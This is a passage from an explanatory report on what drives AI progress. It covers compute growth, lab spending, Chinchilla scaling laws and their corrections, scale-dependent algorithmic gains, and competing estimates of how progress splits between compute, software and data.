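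The amount of new computing power sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Since 2024, it has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Growth may have slowed a little further during that time, but Epoch AI can't yet distinguish this from chance. Any slowdown could also be a pause between chip generations, because Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026.

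Sales of Google's TPUs, which Broadcom helps to make, show how computing power grows through both more chips and better chips. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom's shipments rose by about 65%, to roughly 800,000 chips, while their total computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, as Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports. The average chip was therefore about 1.2 times as powerful as in the previous quarter.

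The biggest data centres have grown even faster than sales. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. In September 2024 the record was about 100,000 H100-equivalents, at a site in Memphis called Colossus 1. By November 2026 it was 1.5 million, at Colossus 2, which belongs to SpaceX, now the parent of Elon Musk's AI developer xAI. At 40% of its top speed, Colossus 2 could do as much arithmetic as GPT-3's whole training run in less than five minutes, though actually training GPT-3 would take longer because the adjustments to the model have to happen one after another.

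Training runs could grow fivefold a year while sales of computing power grew only 2.5-fold, partly because a single run uses a small part of the world's chips and can grow faster than the total for some time. Runs have also become longer. Epoch AI estimates that the length of leading language-model runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. If the computing power available at one site, measured in H100-equivalents, grows 3.3-fold a year and runs also get 1.4 times longer, training compute can grow about 4.6-fold a year.

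The leading developers have also taken a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, to the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, while the world total tripled in 2025. OpenAI still had only about a tenth of the world total.

### What the laboratories spend

Anthropic's spending has grown especially fast:

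| Period | Anthropic's spending on computing |
|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.43 billion |
| 2025 | about $6.8 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $8.9 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | nearly $10 billion |

The first and last figures come from Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, and the 2025 figure comes from press reports that Epoch AI collected. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports the figure for the first half of 2026, which comes from the company's filing for its stock market listing. The sources may not count the same costs, so the jump in the third quarter could be somewhat smaller than it looks. Even so, the company now appears to spend more in three months than it did in all of 2025.

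According to You's analysis, OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year, but from a higher starting point. The company expected to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, around three times as much as in 2025.

Most of Anthropic's computing goes to research and development, and serving customers took less than a third of the $8.9 billion. Research and development includes experiments and the training of models that the company never releases, so it costs much more than the final training runs. Spending on those runs has grown as part of a much bigger investment. Data centres, computing hardware and networks made up 1.4% of the US economy in early 2026, twice the earlier share, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

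### Running AI agents

Counting H100-equivalents can understate how useful the new hardware is. Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) combined chip sales with a measure of how well each chip runs AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools. The world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while total 8-bit computing power had grown only 2.6-fold. On average, each H100-equivalent could therefore do about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier.

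The difference probably has a lot to do with memory. A model generates text one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all the parameters it uses. If a model has 70 billion parameters, stored in 8 bits each on a single H100, reading them takes about 21 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token takes about 0.07 milliseconds at top speed, so the chip spends nearly all its time waiting for memory.

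Companies generate text for many users at once, so that the chip reads the model's parameters once for all of them. But the chip also has to store the keys and values of all the earlier tokens for each user, and an agent can produce a great many tokens during a long task. A chip with more memory can handle more agents at once, and fast links let a group of chips share the work. A GB300 has more than three times as much memory as an H100. It can also use 4-bit numbers, which measures of 8-bit performance don't include.

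## How do methods, data and hardware depend on one another?

A bigger cluster improves a model only if developers use the extra computation for a larger network, more text or both, and a poor choice can waste much of it. To help them choose, researchers fit formulas called scaling laws to the results of many training runs.

### A formula for size and data

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who fitted it to more than 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters:

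L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss at the end of pre-training, and N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. The other letters are constants. Each of the three terms accounts for part of the loss:

- E is the loss that would remain with an endlessly large network and endless text. It isn't zero, because nobody can be sure how a sentence that starts "My sister lives in" will continue.
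- A/N^α is the extra loss from using a network of limited size.
- B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text.

The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, they give

1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Both penalties shrink slowly. Using ten times as many parameters divides the first by about 2.2 (10^0.34), and using ten times as much text divides the second by about 1.9. A developer who increases only parameters or only text soon gains little, because the other penalty stays the same. An infinitely large network trained on Chinchilla's text would still have a loss of 1.85, barely lower than the 1.86 that a network of Chinchilla's size would reach with ten times the text.

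Hardware limits which combinations of model size (N) and training data (D) developers can use, because training takes compute C ≈ 6ND. Methods affect the constants in the loss formula, which apply to one way of training on one kind of text. The formula can leave out the network's shape because shape affects loss surprisingly little. Kaplan and colleagues found that a network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

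### Dividing compute between size and data

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most extra compute should go into bigger networks. For ten times the compute, they recommended a network about five times as large and only about twice as much text. Many developers took a similar approach. GPT-3, Jurassic-1 and Gopher had between 175 billion and 280 billion parameters, but each trained on about 300 billion tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters, trained on only 270 billion.

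Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, so a model trained with ten times the compute should have about 3.2 times as many parameters and train on 3.2 times as many tokens. In one of their three methods, they picked nine compute budgets and trained networks of many sizes with each, giving the smaller networks more text. The smallest networks did badly because they had too few parameters, and the largest because they saw too little text. For each budget, they found the size in between that gave the lowest loss, then fitted a line through the nine best sizes to predict the best size for larger budgets.

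These methods suggested that the best network to train with Gopher's training compute would have 40–70 billion parameters, rather than Gopher's 280 billion. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, scored 67.6% on MMLU, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. Forecasters had expected the best score in June 2023, more than a year later, to be 63.4%.

Hoffmann and colleagues thought the 2020 result was inaccurate mainly because of the schedule for the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the parameters. The earlier team had lowered the rate gradually over about 130 billion tokens in every run. Results taken partway through such a run look worse than those from a shorter run with a schedule matched to its length.

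Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They reproduced the 2020 result, then made one correction at a time, measuring the exponent a in N ∝ C^a, where N is the optimal model size and C is compute. If a is 0.5, model size and data should grow at the same rate, and if it is higher, model size should grow faster.

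| Training setup | Exponent a |
|---|---|
| 2020 setup | 0.84 |
| + compute of the final layer counted | 0.71 |
| + shorter warm-up | 0.60 |
| + batch size and optimiser settings tuned for each network size | 0.50 |

(The 2020 team's own figure was 0.88, which it adjusted to 0.73 because it knew the batch size was unsuitable.)

The final layer turns the network's output into a probability for every possible token. Leaving this layer out of the count understated the compute by about 10% for the larger networks and 90% for the smallest. In the 2020 setup, the learning rate rose from zero during a warm-up of 1.57 billion tokens, which was about as long as the best complete training run for some small networks, or longer. These networks needed extra text to get past the warm-up, so bigger networks appeared to need hardly any more text than small ones. The batches were also so large that the best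 runs for small networks adjusted the network only a few hundred times.

Matching the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57. The final version reached 0.50 without lowering the learning rate at all. So the disagreement came mostly from details of training very small networks, yet the 2020 result influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models.

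### Correcting the Chinchilla constants

The Chinchilla constants had a problem too. It shows up in the predicted loss for different ways of using ten times Chinchilla's compute:

| Model | Loss, published constants | Loss, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| 10× the parameters | 1.891 | 1.929 |
| 10× the tokens | 1.859 | 1.931 |
| 3.2× the parameters and 3.2× the tokens | 1.865 | 1.921 |

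With either set of constants, an even split between model size and data beats putting everything into size. But with the published constants, putting everything into data is slightly better than an even split, which doesn't fit the advice to increase both equally. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found that the published constants imply a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla had 20, and the Chinchilla team's other two methods also supported about 20.

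Besiroglu and colleagues didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the results from a chart, reading the loss from each dot's colour. Refitting the formula gave E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. They traced the difference to two mistakes. The Chinchilla paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The program that fitted the constants had also stopped too early, as one of Chinchilla's lead researchers confirmed.

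At the best split of compute between network size and training text, making the network 1% larger should lower the loss by as much as adding 1% more text. With the corrected constants, either change would lower Chinchilla's loss by about 0.0003, so the model was very well balanced. With the published constants, the extra text would have helped 1.6 times as much as the extra size.

The rule of about 20 tokens per parameter has held up well. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports the same ratio with three ways of counting parameters. But the rule only gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute, and developers also have to cover the cost of inference. The smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, according to van Duijn and colleagues. This takes more training compute than a larger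 model would need to reach the same loss, but the smaller model is much cheaper to run. The best ratio may also depend on the quality of the text, since Besiroglu and colleagues cite a study in which better text called for fewer tokens per parameter.

The formula is also only approximate, because it assumes that extra text lowers the loss of a small network by as much as that of a large one. *Skaling* (2026) tested a formula in which size and data interact, and it mostly predicted losses better. It cut the error by more than 80% in one test of distant extrapolation, but by only about 6% in another.

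### Refinements that help more at larger scale

A better method changes the constants in a scaling law. If it changes an exponent, its advantage grows with every increase in compute.

Gundlach and colleagues wanted to explain an estimate by Anson Ho and other researchers that training language models had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Their first experiments, on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, found much smaller gains. For example, a newer way of encoding the order of tokens improved efficiency by a factor of 1.44, and moving the normalization step from the end of each block to the start improved it by a factor of 1.87. All the changes since the LSTM together gave a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 expected from their separate gains, and four changes made to the transformer since 2017 together gave 1.33 instead of 3.55.

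Gundlach and colleagues suspect that removing components from a modern network one at a time exaggerates their value. Taking out a new component may hurt performance more than adding it originally helped. In the same way, a modern car with a Model T engine might run worse than the Model T did, because its other parts don't suit the old engine.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes. The part of the loss above a floor of 1.9 fell in proportion to C^−0.067 for the LSTM and C^−0.093 for the transformer. To match an LSTM trained with C FLOP, a transformer therefore needs compute that grows only as C^(0.067/0.093), or C^0.72. Its compute advantage grows as C^0.28, nearly doubling with each tenfold increase in C. At the compute levels of 2017, the advantage was about 77-fold.

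An earlier result from Kaplan and colleagues may help explain the advantage. Their LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers did, but were worse at predicting later ones. LSTMs seem to make poorer use of long passages, perhaps because they have to carry everything forward in a running summary.

The change from the 2020 advice to Chinchilla's also depends on scale. By the calculation of Gundlach and colleagues, the two approaches do about equally well at around 10²⁰ FLOP and then move apart. Extending the trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023, gives the following gains over an LSTM:

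| Change | Gain | Doublings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 8.5 | 72% |
| 2020 advice to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 1.9 | 16% |
| Everything else tested or estimated | 2.6× | 1.4 | 12% |
| Together | 3,360× | 11.7 | 100% |

Two changes account for 88% of the total gain, counted in doublings. Without the smaller refinements, a developer would still need 2.6 times as much compute. The figure of 3.7 comes from the published Chinchilla constants. The corrected constants give about 2.4, which doesn't alter the overall pattern. For small training runs of around 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold.

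Mixture-of-experts models may belong with the scale-dependent refinements too. Gundlach and colleagues counted them as a fixed twofold gain. But Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain grew with compute. One found a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP, and the other found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. Hoffmann and colleagues cited earlier work in which the benefit shrank as models got larger, but noted that this work used a fixed amount of text, which could have hidden some of the benefit.

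If a refinement helps mainly in big runs, researchers with small budgets may overlook it. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggests that this is partly why nobody corrected the 2020 advice until 2022. The mistake did little harm until training runs became very large, and finding it took many expensive runs. More hardware can therefore help researchers find better methods as well as use them.

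### Measured progress depends on the comparison

It's hard to state a single rate of progress when the benefit of a refinement depends on the scale of training. In a hypothetical example from Byrnes, a transformer is 10 times as efficient as an LSTM in the training runs of 2018 and 100 times as efficient in the much larger runs of 2025, although nobody improves the transformer in between. Efficiency has then risen tenfold in seven years when measured against the LSTM, but not at all when measured against the 2018 transformer.

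Gundlach and colleagues calculated this effect for a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that use more compute each year. The models' efficiency grows 63% a year relative to an LSTM and 0% a year relative to an ordinary transformer. Both figures are correct, but the 0% is closer to what most people mean by new progress. The 63% growth comes from larger training runs, so some of the gains that researchers attribute to better methods would disappear if compute stopped growing.

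The 3,360-fold estimate is very uncertain. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters and needed roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so reaching the 2023 figure requires extending the trend more than 60,000-fold. If the difference between the two exponents were up to 25% smaller or larger, the total could range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even with the curves held fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, where there are measurements. Across that range, the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain.

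The LSTM's exponent is probably the least reliable part of the estimate. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, but few have tried it with LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. It is also unclear how many developers followed the 2020 advice. The total leaves out better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, reasoning training and everything after 2023. Earlier versions of the paper had different numbers, and some still circulate. For example, Forethought quotes a 91-fold advantage for the transformer at 2017 compute levels, but the current version has 77.

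### Methods that suit the available chips

Hardware also affects which methods researchers pursue. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) coined the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better.

For decades, the available hardware suited neural networks poorly. Ordinary processors were slow at multiplying matrices, and most specialised AI machines built in the 1980s were designed for LISP and Prolog, programming languages suited to systems of logical rules. GPUs suited neural networks much better. The 2012 experiment with YouTube frames used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

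The transformer benefited too, because its calculations suit GPUs. Gundlach and colleagues counted arithmetic operations rather than hours, so the transformer's lead in their experiments doesn't come from keeping GPUs busier, and this fit can't be the only reason it won. The fit probably mattered more because it let developers train transformers at sizes where that lead is large.

Capsule networks were a 2017 attempt to fix weaknesses of convolutional networks in image recognition, such as trouble with rotated objects. Their unusual operations ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea like this would have succeeded on different chips.

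Chip designers have good reasons to design for proven deep learning methods. When Hooker was writing, a new chip took two to three years and typically $30–80 million to develop, and made economic sense only if demand would last more than three years. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimised for transformers could hold back alternatives such as text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage in steps instead of writing it one token at a time.

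Hardware and methods often produce a gain together, which makes it hard to divide the credit. Byrnes imagines a company that buys chips that do arithmetic faster on lower-precision numbers. Its engineers then have to change the training program so that the extra rounding doesn't spoil the model. If the cost of training falls by a factor of 1.3, the company may credit its engineers, while an outsider who looks at the chips' listed speed will credit the hardware.

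### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued that the main lesson of 70 years of AI research is that general methods that make use of computation are the most effective in the long run, by a large margin. Researchers tend to work as if the available computation were fixed, which leaves building in human knowledge as one of the few ways to improve a system. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and before long the general method can use far more of it. Sutton gives the example of chess, where many researchers had tried to program human understanding of the game, but the system that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves.

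The transformer's growing lead fits this argument, as does Mohri and colleagues' finding that unfiltered text eventually beats filtered text in larger models. But being general isn't enough. The LSTM is also a general method that learns from data, but it gained less from extra computation than the transformer did, so researchers still had to invent a better method.

Sutton's explanation also covers only part of the recent boom. He credited the falling cost of computation, but higher spending accounts for about three-quarters of the recent growth in training compute. Large increases in spending can favour general methods just as falling costs do.

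### Using computation to make data

Developers can partly replace new text with more computation, by training on the same text several times or having another model paraphrase it. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) extended the Chinchilla formula to measure how well this works. It replaced D, the number of training tokens, with D + ηD′, where D now counts only fresh tokens and D′ counts repeated or paraphrased ones. The value of each repeated or paraphrased token relative to a fresh one is η, which lies between 0 and 1.

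They trained networks with 14 million to 600 million parameters and found that η falls as D′ grows, so the total benefit levels off, and it does so sooner for larger networks. With 20 fresh tokens per parameter, their fit implies that endless repetition is worth at most about 14 times the original text for a network of 30 million parameters, but only about 4 times for one of 600 million. If the trend continues beyond these small networks, computation becomes a worse substitute for text as models grow.

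At the same ratio, paraphrasing clearly beat repetition only for networks below about 50 million parameters, and even that result may overstate the benefit of paraphrasing. The model that wrote the paraphrases had 1.7 billion parameters, more than any network in the study, so the paraphrases may have passed on some of its knowledge. Qin and colleagues also did not include the compute used for paraphrasing in the training compute.

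Reinforcement learning also uses computation to make data, because the model learns from its own attempts at tasks. Weak models produce few successful attempts to learn from, so larger models may benefit more from this training. Forethought thinks this is likely but found no conclusive evidence.

### Paying for the next generation

Hardware also needs a market. In the late 1980s and the 1990s, several groups built chips for neural networks, but most of the projects were short-lived. Hooker attributes this to the lack of a consumer market, which left too few users to cover the high cost of custom chips. GPUs avoided this problem because people were already buying them for video games.

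Revenue from AI products now helps pay for the chips that train the next model, and a better model attracts more customers. Investors can speed this up by paying for chips before the revenue arrives. If better models stopped bringing in more money, progress could slow because developers would have less to spend on chips and data. They would also gain less from methods like the transformer, whose advantage grows with the size of the training run.

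## How much of the progress came from each driver?

Researchers can estimate the FLOP in a training run, but they have no similar unit for better methods or better data. They usually measure software progress as the improvement that extra compute doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate technological progress, as the growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. This remainder also includes the errors in every other measurement, and estimates of software progress range from less than twofold a year to about 60-fold.

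### Two ways to measure software progress

The simpler way to measure software progress is to choose a test score and track the least training compute that any model has needed to reach it. If that minimum falls from 10²⁴ FLOP to 10²³ in a year, software progress at that score is tenfold a year. Hernandez and Brown did this for ImageNet with networks they trained themselves. Most later studies use published figures for existing models, which avoids the expense of training new ones but often leaves only a few data points for fitting a trend. Anson Ho of Epoch AI gives an example of how this can produce an absurd estimate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. If that pace continued for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million.

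The estimates also depend on the target score. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated that the compute needed for 60% accuracy on ImageNet halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halved about every three weeks. Old methods can reach an easy score with somewhat more compute but may need an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard one, so nearly all the improvement at hard scores looks like software progress.

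The other way is to fit a formula to many models at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, took the Chinchilla formula for loss, dropped the constant E because their data couldn't pin it down, and added a time trend to each of the other terms:

L = A/(N·e^(aY))^α + B/(D·e^(bY))^β

Here Y is the number of years since a reference date, and the constants a and b are the rates at which newer software gets more out of each parameter and each token. Because training compute is about 6ND, effective compute grows at the rate a + b when physical compute stays the same. If the best fit gives a + b = 0.99, effective compute doubles every 0.693/0.99 = 0.7 years, or 8.4 months.

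This approach can use every model with known size, data and loss, including those that set no records. But its estimates are only as reliable as the formula, which assumes that software improves at a steady rate and that all developers have equally good software at any given time.

### Dividing the credit

Even a perfect formula doesn't say how to divide an improvement between inputs that work together. Suppose it predicts these accuracies for a network:

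| | Old compute | New compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old methods | 40% | 60% |
| New methods | 50% | 80% |

The total improvement is 40 points. If the methods change first, they add 10 points and compute then adds 30. If compute changes first, each adds 20. The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, is each input's average contribution over all possible orders. That is 15 points for the methods and 25 for compute, or 37.5% and 62.5% of the improvement. With three inputs, there are six orders to average.

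Some of these combinations never existed, since nobody in 2012 trained a network with the compute of 2022. The researchers have to estimate the accuracy of those combinations from the fitted formula, so any errors in the formula carry over into the Shapley values.

### Image recognition up to 2022

Erdil and Besiroglu applied this to ImageNet. They extended an existing collection of 124 image classifiers and fitted a formula with training compute, number of training images and year of publication. These are some of the results, where ResNet-50 is a network with residual connections and ViT-e is a large transformer for images:

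| Improvement | Better methods | More compute | More data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | none |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 to ViT-e | 34% | 41% | 25% |

Data contributed nothing in the first row because both networks trained on the same number of images. Across all the pairs it compares, Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* attributes 25–70% of the progress to methods, 30–55% to compute and, where the amount of data had grown, roughly 10–30% to data. It summarizes the split as roughly 45% compute, 45% methods and 10% data.

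Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that better methods halved the compute needed every nine months, with a 95% range of 4 to 25 months. Hernandez and Brown had found a halving time of 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu think that is too long, partly because AlexNet's accuracy is easy to match and because old networks run better when researchers rebuild them with modern software libraries.

### Language models up to 2023

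Ho and colleagues collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, along with their losses on Wikipedia articles and another standard collection of text. They compared about 90 versions of their formula by repeatedly leaving out a model, fitting each version to the rest and checking how well it predicted the missing model's loss. In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

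Extending these results over 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain in software efficiency. Physical compute grew about a million-fold in the same period. That is about 14.4 doublings from software and 19.9 from physical compute, so physical compute accounts for 58% of the doublings in effective compute.

The Shapley values from the same study give scale a larger share, attributing 60–95% of the improvement to bigger networks and datasets and 5–40% to software. Scale accounts for 81% of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to GPT-3, and for 93% of the improvement from an early 2018 transformer to GPT-3. These shares come from differences in predicted performance between particular models, while the 58% comes from average growth rates, so they need not match. Depending on the calculation, the study can support the claim that scale contributed "a bit more than half" of the progress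 or "nearly all" of it.

Ho and colleagues also estimated that switching to the transformer was equivalent to a 7.2-fold increase in compute, or about a fifth of software progress over nine years. Gundlach and colleagues later extrapolated a 352-fold gain. Much of the gap probably arises because the transformer's advantage hardly grows with scale in Ho and colleagues' 2024 formula.

A more basic problem with the data is that researchers tended to introduce better methods and bigger training runs at the same time, so it is hard to separate their effects with any formula.

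### Does compute explain 80–90% of performance at the frontier?

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, asked whether some companies know how to build better models than others. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, from 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, excluding reasoning models. They converted each score to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, and estimated how much these values depended on training compute, release period and developer.

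Across all 809 models, compute explained only 32% of the differences in performance. Nearly half were specific to individual models. That isn't very surprising, because most models were versions of 211 base models, and versions of the same base model usually had the same recorded compute.

The result was very different for the best models. Compute accounted for 77% of the performance of Llama 2 70B, the top model in the first part of their data, and 88% of the performance of GPT-4.5, the top model in the last part. These shares describe how each model reached its own score. For the improvement from one to the other, the estimates were:

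| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Software progress shared by all developers | +0.7 |
| The developer's own techniques | +0.3 |
| Features of the particular model | −1.3 |
| Total (after rounding) | +2.5 |

Compute alone would have raised the score by more than it actually rose, because GPT-4.5 scored lower than the formula predicted for an OpenAI model of its size.

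This may overstate the role of compute. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.5's training compute, and the figure Mertens and colleagues used, about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, is eight times Mohri and colleagues' estimate for the largest current pre-training runs. With the lower figure and the rest of the fit unchanged, compute would contribute about 2.2 instead of 2.9, which is still most of the total. Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the models whose size they had taken from outside estimates, and scale was still the main source of improvement at the frontier.

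A bigger problem is that the study starts from Llama 2, which came out in July 2023, four months after GPT-4, a stronger model. Measured from Llama 2, training compute at the frontier grew about 5,000-fold in under two years, compared with about 13-fold at the usual rate of fivefold a year. The study estimates that shared software progress was 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5-fold a year. If compute grew fivefold a year, it would account for a little under 60% of the growth in effective compute, about the same share as in the 2024 study.

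Away from the frontier, efficiency mattered much more. The least compute that a major developer needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, after a correction for guessing, fell 50-fold over the period, or about 8,000-fold if small developers are included. DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft got 60 times as much. Some of Microsoft's lead may come from training its small Phi models on synthetic data that other models helped to produce. Even within one company, the most efficient tenth of models were at least 41 times as efficient as the least efficient tenth.

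### Catching up and moving ahead

Matching last year's best model is easier than beating this year's. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, distinguishes catch-up progress from frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to repeat an existing result. Frontier progress is the contribution of better software to results nobody has achieved before.

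Catch-up progress is easier to measure than frontier progress because both models exist. Measuring frontier progress requires knowing how much compute the old methods would need to match the new result, and usually nobody has tried to match it that way. If a method helps more in larger runs, the two measures can differ even when both are accurate, because scaling new methods down to match an old model gives a smaller gain than scaling old methods up to match a new one. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) also raises this difficulty.

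Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests. For scores of 5, 10, 15 and so on, Scher found the models that reached that score with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year at the median score level. The average across levels, weighted towards those with better data, was 57-fold a year, which the title rounds to 60.

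The rates at individual levels ran from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. One reason for this range is that the first model to reach a level can be inefficient. Grok 3 was the first to pass 45 points, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about a week later with roughly a tenth of the compute, although software had not improved tenfold in that week. A commenter suspected that Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model accounted for the whole result. Scher removed both, which lowered the average to 44-fold but left the median at 16-fold, and the commenter withdrew the objection.

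Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba illustrate the trend. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the training compute and did better on tests. That is equivalent to cutting training compute about 40-fold a year. But Qwen3 reasons at length before it answers, so it uses more compute to run than the older model, which offsets part of the saving in training.

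Scher's overall estimate for catch-up progress is 20-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

### What is the best estimate of the yearly rate?

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed models on a common scale for many tests. They estimated how much extra compute raises a model's position on that scale and treated the rest of the improvement over time as software progress. Their main estimate was that efficiency rose sixfold a year. However, Scher points out that they estimated the effect of extra compute from only 12 models, all from the Llama family.

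*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) used METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) combined three estimates from training with one from the falling cost of running models.

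| Estimate | Software progress per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | about 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3× | 2–40× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 2–50× |
| Anson Ho's best guess, February 2026 | 10× | 2–50× |
| Scher, catch-up only | 20× | 2–200× |

(The range for the 2024 study is a later recalculation with updated data. It is much wider than the original one.)

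Anson Ho's figure is a personal judgement based on most of the other evidence, and it is meant to cover both pre-training and post-training. Ho warns that it might change from one day to the next. GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 are almost six years apart, so tenfold progress a year would imply a nearly million-fold gain in efficiency between them, which is hard to explain because their architectures are fairly similar. Ho thinks better data and methods that help more at larger scale explain much of this gain, but isn't sure they explain all of it.

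A simpler comparison gives a lower rate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scored much higher on MMLU. Epoch AI converts that gain to an improvement of 2- to 5-fold a year.

Controlled experiments give even lower estimates. Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months is equivalent to a gain of about 1.7-fold a year, and the NanoGPT speedrun and Patel and Han's experiments both gave about 1.6-fold. Those experiments used small models and no reasoning training, so they probably miss a good deal of progress.

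### How much the shares move

Compute and software multiply to give effective compute, so their shares have to come from logarithms. If training compute grows fivefold a year and software progress is threefold, compute's share is

log 5/(log 5 + log 3) ≈ 59%

Changing only the rate of software progress gives very different answers:

| Software progress per year | Compute's share | Software's share |
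|---|---|---|
| 1.6× (small experiments) | 77% | 23% |
| 2× (low end of Anson Ho's range) | 70% | 30% |
| 3× (2024 study) | 59% | 41% |
| 10× (Anson Ho's best guess) | 41% | 59% |
| 50× (high end of the range) | 29% | 71% |

Based on the evidence, compute could be responsible for most of the growth or for less than a third of it. This makes forecasts uncertain too. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites annual growth of about fourfold in compute and sixfold in efficiency, which multiply to 24-fold, but its forecast uses a cautious figure of about tenfold.

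These shares also cover two drivers rather than three, because "compute" includes the use of more training text and "software" includes better text. Patel and Han's experiments attributed about two-thirds of software progress to data, counted in doublings. If that were true of full-size models, tenfold software progress would mean roughly 41% for compute, 39% for better data and 20% for refinements. Higher spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth in compute, so cheaper computation would account for only about 10% of the total progress. This calculation is only an illustration, because it applies results from tiny models to huge ones.

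### Problems with the estimates

The statistical studies compare developers who chose their own amounts of compute and data. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows how this can bias the results. If the laboratories with the best methods also train on the most data, the formula will attribute some of the improvement from methods to data and underestimate software progress. But laboratories with very good methods might instead use less data than their rivals because they need less. The formula will then underestimate the value of data and overestimate software progress.

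Whitfill simulated both cases with the real dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study. When true progress was 45% a year, a moderate link between good methods and more data lowered the estimate to 16.5%, and an equally strong link between good methods and less data raised it to 93%.

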